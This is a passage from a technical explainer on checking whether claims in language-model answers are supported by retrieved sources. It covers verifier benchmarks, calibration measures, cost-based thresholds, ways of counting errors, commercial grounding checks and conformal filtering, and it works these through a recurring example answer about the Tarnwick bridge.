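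Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on long answers that four small models gave to 76 questions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as the system flags more claims. With Llama 3B, FRANQ scored 0.140 and AlignScore alone scored 0.075. FRANQ's main version came first or second for three of the four models. A score of 0.140 is still low and means that most of the claims FRANQ flagged were true. False claims were rare in this data, which lowers the score for every method.

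On short answers, FRANQ's lead over the best sampling method was slight (0.631 against 0.629 with Llama 3B). In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o insert wrong dates, people or places into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore then identified wrong answers no better than chance, because a false passage can support a false claim. A version of FRANQ that relied more on the model's own memory did best, just ahead of the memory score alone.

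### Verifiers trained for the task

Builders can also train a small model solely to judge whether a text supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter model this way without human labels. A larger model rewrote 86,024 web documents in 18 styles, so that the verifier would not learn only the style of web pages, and then wrote one claim per document. Half of the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something it did not contain.

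Next, a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model each judged every claim and justified the verdict. The researchers paired the two responses, treating the large model's as the one to imitate and the small model's as the one to avoid. They kept a pair only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models both preferred its response, which left 75,360 pairs for training. The trained verifier returns a verdict and a justification that cites the document.

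Most such verifiers report results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that joins 11 datasets of human-labelled claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the benchmark as testing whether evidence documents support a statement, so it measures faithfulness. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they pass and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. In the RAGTruth part, 15,102 of 16,371 claims are supported, so a verifier that passed every claim would have an ordinary accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

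In the Tarnwick answer, a threshold of 0.9 passes two of the three supported claims and rejects both unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. A threshold of 0.7 passes all three supported claims but rejects only one of the two unsupported ones, for 75%.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading results as of 15 November 2026. The table adds some older verifiers and the final HalluGuard scores from the published version of *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026).

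| Verifier | Parameters | All 11 datasets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Undisclosed | 75.9% | 84.3% |

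Nimble and Clef are decision models, a type of model that several companies released in 2026. They return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and do not generate text. GauntletScore asks two decision models questions about each part of a claim. If either is not confident that the claim is supported, GauntletScore also puts the questions to a general frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, acknowledge that its 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max is not meaningful, since their confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%.

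The best system in the table scores only about two points higher than MiniCheck-7B, a 2024 model, even though language models have improved greatly since then. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and all the leading systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets.

High scores also do not always transfer to other data. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact for a verifier with only 1 billion parameters, but its training data came from the same benchmark. The same paper reports that MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than chance, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested MiniCheck-7B on answers from coding agents. It flagged every hallucinated answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, so a system that withheld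 them all would have withheld as many good answers as bad ones.

Claims are also harder to check against long sources. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and about 76 to 77% for those over 400, although the mix of datasets also changes with length. Its largest gain over other verifiers came on news articles paired with summaries several sentences long, where it scored 76.5%, compared with 70.1% for the next best system. Much of that gain came from checking the summary one sentence at a time, which made a single wrong detail less likely to be missed among correct ones. This comparison included only 57 unsupported summaries, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them.

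### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in cost and in the errors they make. In a comparison by do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra and a decision model called Jev checked the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, a gap well within the margin of error, but Astra cost 187 times as much ($8.93 per thousand claims, compared with about 5 cents). Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra, but wrongly rejected fewer supported claims. Astra is therefore the safer of the two for a filter whose main job is to stop unsupported claims.

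GauntletScore's errors show the same trade-off. It passes 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its decision models, used alone, passes 89.1% and catches 66.6%. GauntletScore's strictness hurt more than it helped on WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, where it passed only 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model. In a sample of its errors there, it had often rejected fair paraphrases or rejected claims over a trivial missing detail.

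Because Jev is cheap, a system could use it for most claims and send only the doubtful ones to Astra. Do Rosario and Atef found that this matched Astra's balanced accuracy for $2.92 per thousand claims, though it let through more unsupported claims (19.2%). Sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well. Choosing which claims to send depends on separating Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and Jev's probabilities did this less well than they separated supported from unsupported claims.

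### Why a bad ranking costs content

A filter keeps the highest-ranked claims whatever threshold *t* it uses. Stretching the scale, for example by doubling or squaring the scores, changes which *t* to use, but the filter still cannot keep a lower-ranked claim while dropping a higher-ranked one. Calibration, which the next section covers, usually preserves the ranking too.

The Tarnwick system therefore cannot remove the claim about the engineer without also removing the claim about the ferry, so one misplaced score makes it lose one of its three supported claims. If the verifier had given the engineer claim a score of 0.97, removing it would have meant removing every other claim too.

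AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim outscores a randomly chosen unsupported one. The Tarnwick answer has three supported and two unsupported claims, and the verifier orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. If the claim about the engineer scored 0.97, the AUROC would be 0.50. AUROC is useful for comparing verifiers, but it gives every pair equal weight. When a filter has to remove every unsupported claim, the highest-scoring one determines how many supported claims are removed too.

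The mistake also affects other answers, because a system normally applies one threshold to all questions. If unsupported claims often score around 0.84, the threshold has to be higher than that for every question, and even answers with no unsupported claims lose any supported claim that scores below it. Sinha's result on HaluEval is an extreme case. On a scale where higher means more suspect, hallucinated responses averaged 0.332 and faithful ones 0.302. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required lowering the cut-off to 0.060, which also flagged every faithful response.

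## From a score to a decision: calibration, costs and what counts as an error

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who deploys a verifier has to choose one, as *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes. The scores must be calibrated for a threshold of 0.8 to keep only claims that are at least 80% likely to be supported.

### Calibration and ranking

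A calibrated score matches observed frequency. Of all the claims scored 0.8, about 80% are supported, and the same holds at every other value:

P(supported | score = *t*) = *t* for every *t*

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast.

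A score can be calibrated and still useless for ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its own overall accuracy as its confidence. Three of the five Tarnwick claims are supported, so a verifier that scored every claim 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on that answer, but a filter using those scores could only keep all five or remove all five. A verifier can also rank claims perfectly while being poorly calibrated. If it gave 0.3 to each supported claim and 0.2 to each unsupported one, a threshold of 0.5 would remove all five.

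Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from being calibrated. It sorts the claims into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of claims that are supported. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share supported in bin β − average score in bin β|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of claims in bin β and *N* the total. If 200 claims score between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85, and 140 of them are supported, the gap for that bin is 0.15.

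*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports both poor discrimination and poor calibration for a single baseline method with Llama 3.1 8B, on different datasets. On trivia questions, the method's ECE was only 0.013, but its AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.794, but its ECE was 0.363.

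ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, the Tarnwick scores have an ECE of 0.32, and with a single bin, 0.15. The verifier that scores everything 0.6 gets a perfect 0 either way. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. It comes to 0.19 for the Tarnwick scores and 0.24 for the constant 0.6, so it gives some credit for ranking. (Five claims are far too few to judge a real verifier by any of these measures.)

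### Recalibrating a score

If a verifier's scores are systematically too high or too low, its builders can correct them with labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. In the form that *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses, a score *s* becomes

σ(*u* × logit(*s*) + *v*)

where logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on the labelled examples chooses *u* and *v*. Suppose that a large set of earlier claims gave *u* = 1 and *v* = −0.8 for the Tarnwick verifier, which would mean that it had been overconfident. Its five scores would become:

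| Claim | Original score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening date | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2. Five arches | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 3. Engineer (unsupported) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4. Ferry | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 5. Flood (unsupported) | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never goes down as the original score goes up. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve, which makes it more flexible, but with few labels it can fit chance patterns in the data.

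The engineer claim still outranks the ferry claim. Platt scaling would reverse the order only if *u* were negative, and *Provable Limits* found it positive in all 22 model and task combinations it tested. Changing the order requires new information. *R2VC*, for instance, fits a logistic regression to 10,000 held-out examples using the verifier's score and other inputs such as the generator's token probabilities and the number of passages used. The system gives a verdict only if both the original and recalibrated scores are high enough.

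Recalibration often reduces ECE substantially. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that compares chemical claims with reference databases. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.088. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the confidence that models state in words. For one model, ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.038 on one dataset but only from 0.291 to 0.160 on another, and where it started at 0.014, it rose slightly to 0.019.

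### How well calibrated current scores are

Verifiers trained for the task seem to be fairly well calibrated. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measured an ECE between 0.066 and 0.116 for Jev, the decision model described above, on LLM-AggreFact and on a benchmark of edited summaries. An error of that size still matters at a strict threshold, because a claim scored 0.95 might have only a 0.85 chance of being supported.

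Off-the-shelf entailment models can be much worse calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), which tested 600 responses from small models, entailment scores had an ECE of 0.368, and 74% of them fell in the top bin. When most claims score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 removes few of them. Scores based on repeated samples are also poorly calibrated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that such scores often ranked claims usefully, with the best AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 depending on the model and dataset, but their ECE was rarely below 0.1.

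The confidence that a model states in words is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported 88% confidence on average, and that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. On an easy version of one task, the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when they were right 92.0% of the time. A fixed correction would therefore improve calibration on some questions and worsen it on others. Many models also rounded to the nearest 5%, which leaves few distinct thresholds for a filter to use. Thresholds may be almost useless with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

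Larger models do better, though not uniformly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human tester with internet access. The researchers stress that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

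Retrieval can make stated confidence less reliable. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. Average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and retriever. In a controlled test, the researchers gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, then added two unhelpful passages. The models became more confident when the added passages were irrelevant, or related but uninformative. When the added passages contradicted the right answer, confidence hardly changed, but it became a much poorer guide to correctness. These results concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the passages support it, but they are still a reason to recalibrate the generator's own confidence before using it as the verifier's score.

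### Choosing the threshold from costs

With a calibrated score, the threshold follows from how much errors cost. Suppose that keeping a supported claim is worth *b* to the reader, that keeping an unsupported claim costs *c*, and that removing a claim is worth 0. If a claim has probability *p* of being supported, keeping it is worth, on average,

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*), so the system should keep a claim only if its score exceeds that value. If an unsupported claim does four times as much harm as a supported one does good, the bar is 4/5, or 0.8. At nine to one it is 0.9. With *b* = 1, the Tarnwick claims have these expected values:

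| Claim | Score | Value at 4 to 1 | Value at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening date | 0.96 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| 2. Five arches | 0.91 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 3. Engineer (unsupported) | 0.84 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 4. Ferry | 0.70 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5. Flood (unsupported) | 0.35 | −2.25 | −5.50 |

At four to one, the system keeps the first three claims, including the one about the engineer. Two supported claims and one unsupported claim are worth 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so the reader would have been better off with no answer. At nine to one, the system keeps only the opening date and the arches.

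A single bad outcome does not show that the rule is wrong, since even with calibrated scores about one in six claims scored 0.84 would be unsupported. But if the verifier is overconfident in the way supposed above, the rule should be applied to recalibrated scores. After recalibration, the engineer claim scores 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 on the recalibrated scores is equivalent to about 0.9 on the original ones, so a builder who skipped recalibration and kept the 0.8 threshold would accept more errors than the stated costs justify.

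The rule also assumes that removing a supported claim does no harm beyond the loss of its value. But a medical answer that omits a warning about a drug interaction may be dangerous. If removing a supported claim does additional harm *d*, the threshold falls to *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *d* = 5, it is 0.6 instead of 0.9. High stakes therefore do not always justify a high threshold, and a system might reasonably use a lower one for warnings than for reassurances.

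The same arithmetic applies to whole answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Under that scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low threshold for many uses.

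### Four ways to count errors

The cost rule treats each claim separately. A reader may instead care whether an answer contains any error, or how often the system is wrong when it answers. People who ask for "a 5% error rate" could mean at least four things.

Suppose a system with a fixed threshold receives 100 questions. For 50 of them, filtering removes every claim. For each of another 40, the system returns ten claims, all supported. For each of the last 10, it returns two claims, one of which is unsupported.

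| Quantity | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at a fixed threshold | Unsupported claims kept, divided by all claims kept | 10 of 420, or 2.4% |
| False discovery rate (FDR), taken per response | Unsupported share of the kept claims in each response, averaged over all responses (an empty response counts as 0) | (10 × 0.5) / 100, or 5% |
| Chance of any unsupported claim | Responses with at least one unsupported claim, divided by all responses | 10 of 100, or 10% |
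| Error rate among questions answered | Responses with at least one unsupported claim, divided by non-empty responses | 10 of 50, or 20% |

The same output has an error rate of 2.4%, 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the measure. The first figure is low because the long, clean answers contribute most of the claims. The second, the FDR, gives every response equal weight, so the short, bad answers count for more. Defining the FDR over a large batch of pooled claims instead brings it close to the first figure. The last two figures differ only in whether the 50 empty responses count as successes.

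The terminology adds to the confusion. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) use "false discovery rate" to mean the error rate among answered questions. They judge each answer right or wrong as a whole, so each answer counts as one discovery.

The error rate among answered questions can mislead unless it is reported with coverage, the share of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors, but it correctly answers only about 5% of all questions, compared with 72% for the second. The figures also don't show which model is better at detecting its own errors, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

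### How small error rates add up

The more claims an answer contains, the further its error rate rises above the error rate of a single claim. If ten claims are independent and each has a 0.95 probability of being supported, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though the expected share of unsupported claims is only 5%. For all ten to be supported with probability 0.95, each claim would need a probability of about 0.995. The responses in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* contained about 25 claims each, which would raise the required probability per claim to about 0.998. Few verifiers are calibrated well enough to distinguish a probability of 0.995 from one of 0.95.

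In the short Tarnwick answer, a threshold of 0.9 keeps two claims, with scores of 0.96 and 0.91. If the scores are calibrated and the claims are independent, the chance that both are supported is 0.96 × 0.91, or about 87%. So even in an answer this short, every claim can pass the threshold while the chance that the whole answer is supported is below 90%.

Real errors tend to cluster, so the chance that every claim is correct is higher than independence would imply. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies for the same study, 72% of its claims were correct, and a sentence held about five claims on average. If errors were independent, only about 20% of sentences would be entirely correct, but 46% were. The comparison is rough, since sentences vary in length and the claim count left out subjective statements, but it makes sense that a model that knows little about a person makes several mistakes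 in the same place. A builder who cannot assume independence can use a simpler bound, which is that the chance of at least one unsupported claim is never more than the sum of the individual chances. If each of ten claims has a 0.995 probability of being supported, the chance that any is unsupported is at most 5%.

The two criteria also respond differently to a stricter threshold. Removing more claims can't add an unsupported one, so the chance of any unsupported claim falls or stays the same, but the share of unsupported claims can rise. At a threshold of 0.7, the Tarnwick system keeps four claims, one of which (25%) is unsupported. At 0.8, it drops the supported claim about the ferry but keeps the unsupported one about the engineer, so the share rises to one in three. This is partly why the two criteria use different methods for computing a threshold, which the next two sections describe.

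### Which criterion suits which use

For a summary of a patient's record, the right quantity to limit is usually the chance that at least one claim is unsupported. A doctor may act on any sentence, and one invented diagnosis can do harm even if every other statement is sound. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* similarly suggests rating a whole response by its lowest-scoring claim in high-risk uses, although the average score tracked overall accuracy better.

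Meeting this criterion can require removing much of an answer. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a short GPT-3.5 Turbo answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering it with a target of 90% probability that no false claims remained removed nearly all the text. With an improved score and a 63% target, the filter kept nearly all of it. A 63% assurance is not much use to a patient, so it may be better to refer such a question to a person than to choose either filtered answer.

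The FDR is a better fit for a literature search. A researcher who receives forty claims about earlier studies will open the sources anyway, so two unsupported claims waste a few minutes. Requiring all forty to be supported would remove many useful leads. If the researcher reads each answer separately, the FDR should be calculated per response, because the rate over the whole batch can be low even when a few answers are mostly wrong.

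A help desk that gives short answers and passes difficult questions to staff should limit the error rate among the questions it answers and report the share of questions it answers. The error rate at a fixed threshold suits a system that extracts claims into a database, where users look up entries one by one and never see the original answer. This error rate is also the easiest to monitor, because a team can label a random sample of kept claims each week.

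Calibrated scores give some control over the share of kept claims that are unsupported, without further work. If every kept claim scores at least *t*, that share is on average at most 1 − *t*, and usually less, because most kept claims score above *t*. Lee and colleagues prove a similar link for whole answers. The result depends on exact calibration, and calibration is never quite exact.

### Thresholds in commercial grounding checks

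The large cloud providers sell ready-made verifiers for RAG systems, and their documentation describes the threshold much more loosely. Amazon's service gives each response one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, customers can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99, and the service can block the whole response if either score is below its threshold. Because it does not filter individual claims, it would either show the Tarnwick answer with both unsupported claims or withhold all five claims.

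AWS calls a threshold of 0.7 a reasonable starting point for conversational and reasoning uses on its newer Standard tier. It warns that the same response can score differently on the older Classic tier, which also gives lower scores to reasonable inferences, and tells customers who switch tiers to test their thresholds on their own data. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* adds that a finance application may need a high threshold, which will block more responses. Neither guide gives the number of ungrounded responses that pass at 0.7 or any other threshold.

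Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the supplied texts support all of it. The threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strong the evidence must be before the service attaches a citation. In Google's example about the film *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because half of it is wrong. The two-sentence answer that contains it gets an overall support score of 0.54, which Google says "loosely approximates" the share of claims that are grounded. Customers can also request a score for each sentence, which a filter needs.

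If these scores were calibrated probabilities, the cost rule would give the suggested thresholds a meaning. A threshold of 0.7 would suit someone who thinks an ungrounded response is about 2.3 times as harmful as a grounded one is useful, and a threshold of 0.6 would imply a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Neither company says that its scores are calibrated. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an equivalent service that offers even less control. It describes medical and generic settings, which adjust the detector's sensitivity, but no threshold for customers to set. The service returns a yes-or-no result and the proportion of the text that it flags as ungrounded.

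None of these guides gives a guaranteed error rate. The rate depends on each customer's documents and questions, so customers have to measure it themselves. Amazon's service makes this feasible because it can run without blocking anything, and AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the score among the values the service returns for each response. A customer could record the scores for a few hundred real responses, have people label which ones the sources support, and use the results to choose a threshold.

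## Conformal filtering: making it likely that every kept claim is supported

Conformal filtering uses a set of labelled responses, such as a few hundred real ones, to choose a confidence threshold. The user sets an error level α, and the probability that a new response contains no unsupported claim after filtering is then provably at least 1 − α. A threshold chosen only so that, say, 90% of the labelled responses contain no unsupported claim after filtering may do slightly worse on new responses, because it was fitted to the labelled ones. Conformal filtering corrects for this, and it does not require the verifier's scores to be calibrated.

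Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed the method from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right answer is in the set. With free text, the set is far too large to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto use an answer to represent the set of all statements that entail it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the true statement "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so the answer is correct. A less specific answer has a larger set and is therefore more likely to be correct. The simplest way to make a long answer less specific is to delete claims from it.

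### Computing the threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will receive. Run the system on them, split each answer into claims and score every claim with the verifier.
2. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each response *i*, record *r*ᵢ, the highest score of any unsupported claim. If the response has no unsupported claim, treat *r*ᵢ as lower than any possible score.
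4. Sort the *n* values from smallest to largest and take the one ranked *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold τ.
5. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above τ.

*r*ᵢ is the lowest threshold that would have made response *i* fully supported. For the Tarnwick answer it is 0.84, the score of the claim about the engineer. The flood claim, which scores 0.35, does not affect *r*ᵢ, because any threshold that removes the engineer claim removes the flood claim too. An annotator who works down from the highest-scoring claim can therefore stop at the first unsupported one.

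Step 5 follows Chen and colleagues' version. Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims that score at or above the threshold and add a little random noise to the scores to prevent ties.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new response also has a value *r*, which is unknown because nobody has labelled its claims. If there are no ties, this value is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions when sorted with the *n* calibration values, so the chance that it is among the first *k* is *k*/(*n* + 1).

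If the new value is among the first *k*, it is no higher than τ, the *k*th smallest calibration value. Every unsupported claim in the new response then scores τ or less, and the filter removes them all. So

P(every kept claim is supported) ≥ *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The second inequality holds because *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) when no two calibration values are equal. With many labelled responses, the filter is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary.

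The *n* + 1 corrects for applying the threshold to a new response that was not used to set it. With 20 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the conformal rule takes the 19th value, and a new response passes with probability 19/21, or just over 90%. Taking the 18th value would let 18 of the 20 calibration responses pass, which is exactly 90%, but a new response would pass with probability 18/21, or only about 86%.

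The guarantee doesn't depend on what the scores mean. Recalibrating them, for example with Platt scaling, would normally change the threshold to match, so the filter would keep the same claims. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but with a poor verifier the threshold is high and the filter removes most of the text.

### The Tarnwick answer at three error levels

Suppose a team has labelled 19 responses from the Tarnwick system, and the three largest recorded values are 0.81, 0.88 and 0.97. The threshold then depends on α as follows:

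| Error level α | Rank *k* | Threshold τ | Claims kept | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17 | 0.81 | Opening date, arches, engineer | No |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.88 | Opening date, arches | Yes |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.97 | None | Yes, by convention |

At α = 0.15, the filter keeps the unsupported claim that Edmund Varley designed the bridge. This does not break the guarantee, which allows three responses in twenty to contain an unsupported claim. The Tarnwick value of 0.84 ranks 18th of 20 when added to the 19 calibration values, just outside the first 17.

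At α = 0.05, a single calibration response sets the threshold. If an annotator had wrongly marked that response's 0.97 claim as unsupported, the mistake alone could have removed every claim from the Tarnwick answer. With 199 calibration responses, the threshold for the same α would be the tenth-largest value, so one unusual response would affect it much less.

When α is below 0.05, the threshold would have to be the 20th of 19 values, which does not exist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) then sets the threshold so that no claim can pass. The threshold is therefore useful only if α is at least 1/(*n* + 1). An error level of 1% requires at least 99 labelled responses, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

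The earlier estimate of an 87% chance that the opening-date and arches claims are both supported assumed calibrated scores and independent errors. The 90% guarantee at α = 0.10 needs neither assumption, but it is an average over all the responses the system might produce, not an estimate for these two claims. The chance that every kept claim is supported can be well below 90% for one kind of question if it is higher for others, so some later methods set a separate threshold for each group of questions.

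The 1 − α guarantee applies to whole responses, and a response fails if even one of its kept claims is unsupported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns against reading 1 − α as the share of kept claims that are supported. Empty responses count as successes, so the error rate among the questions answered can be higher than α.

### The original experiment

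Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method in the winter of 2023–24 on GPT-4, which answered from memory without retrieving anything. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, Google search questions from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. GPT-4 also split its answers into claims and merged the ones that were kept. They labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They accepted factual and subjective claims and rejected false and unverifiable ones. The method's guarantee applies to whatever the labels record, so theirs concerned factuality. A RAG system gets a guarantee about support only if the annotators judge claims against the retrieved text.

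The best results came from a frequency score, which rates a claim by how many of five further GPT-4 answers support it. On the biographies, filtering raised the share of responses without a factual error from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the other two datasets, Natural Questions and MATH, about 75% of GPT-4's responses were fully correct before filtering. Filtering raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed roughly a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

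To check the guarantee, the researchers split each set of 50 responses in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured factuality on the other. Average factuality closely matched the target, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 responses, and the rest comes from the threshold, which depends on which responses are in the calibration set. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new questions, so a team that labels one small set and uses the same threshold for months could stay above or below its target the whole time.

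The filtered texts show what is lost more clearly than the percentages do. GPT-4 had written a paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore that covered his party, his campaigns and his historical research. After filtering, all that remained was that he was a political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. For a Colombian high jumper, the filter removed every claim. Following its instructions for this case, the merger replied that it was uncertain of the details and recommended a search engine. GPT-4 also got one of the powers wrong in a MATH problem that asked for the sum of three powers of *i*. The filter removed that step, leaving a correct but unfinished solution.

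The merger is also a weak point in the guarantee. The proof covers the list of kept claims, and it covers the final text only if the merger neither adds nor drops anything. In a biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar, the filter removed the claim that he had polio, but the merged text still included the claim that he took up sport "despite his condition". Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text so that users can compare them.

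Filtering can remove a larger share of claims on other questions. When Cherian and colleagues applied the frequency score to medical questions at α = 0.10, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. Replacing that score with a learned combination of four scores raised the average to 39% at the same error level.

### Requiring only a fraction of the claims to be right

Some users may accept a few errors in order to keep more of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore describe a variant that aims for at least a fraction *a* of the kept claims to be factual, again with probability at least 1 − α. The only change is in step 3, which now records the lowest threshold for which it and every stricter threshold meet this requirement.

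In the Tarnwick answer, two-thirds of the claims are supported if the filter keeps the top three, three-quarters if it keeps the top four, and three-fifths if it keeps all five. If *a* is two-thirds, the recorded value falls from 0.84 to 0.35, so this response would lower the threshold considerably. If *a* is 0.7, the value stays at 0.84 even though keeping four claims would satisfy the requirement, because the final threshold might keep only three, which would not satisfy it.

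Mohri and Hashimoto set *a* to 0.7 for biographies, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.9 for search questions. The filter removed only slightly fewer claims than under the strict requirement, probably partly because the answers were short. At *a* = 0.9, even one error among fewer than ten kept claims violates the relaxed requirement, so for those responses it is the same as the strict one.

### Conformal-RAG: scoring claims against retrieved documents

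The frequency score makes no use of documents. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapt the method to RAG under the name Conformal-RAG. They keep the threshold calculation and change the score and the labels. For a question *x*, a claim *c* and retrieved documents *d*, the score is

*R*(*c*) = max(0, max over *d* of cos(*x*, *d*) × cos(*c*, *d*))

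Each cosine measures the similarity of two embeddings. If one document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the product is 0.72. If another has similarities of 0.4 and 0.95, the product is 0.38. The claim's score is the larger product, 0.72. A claim therefore scores high only if some document is similar to both the claim and the question.

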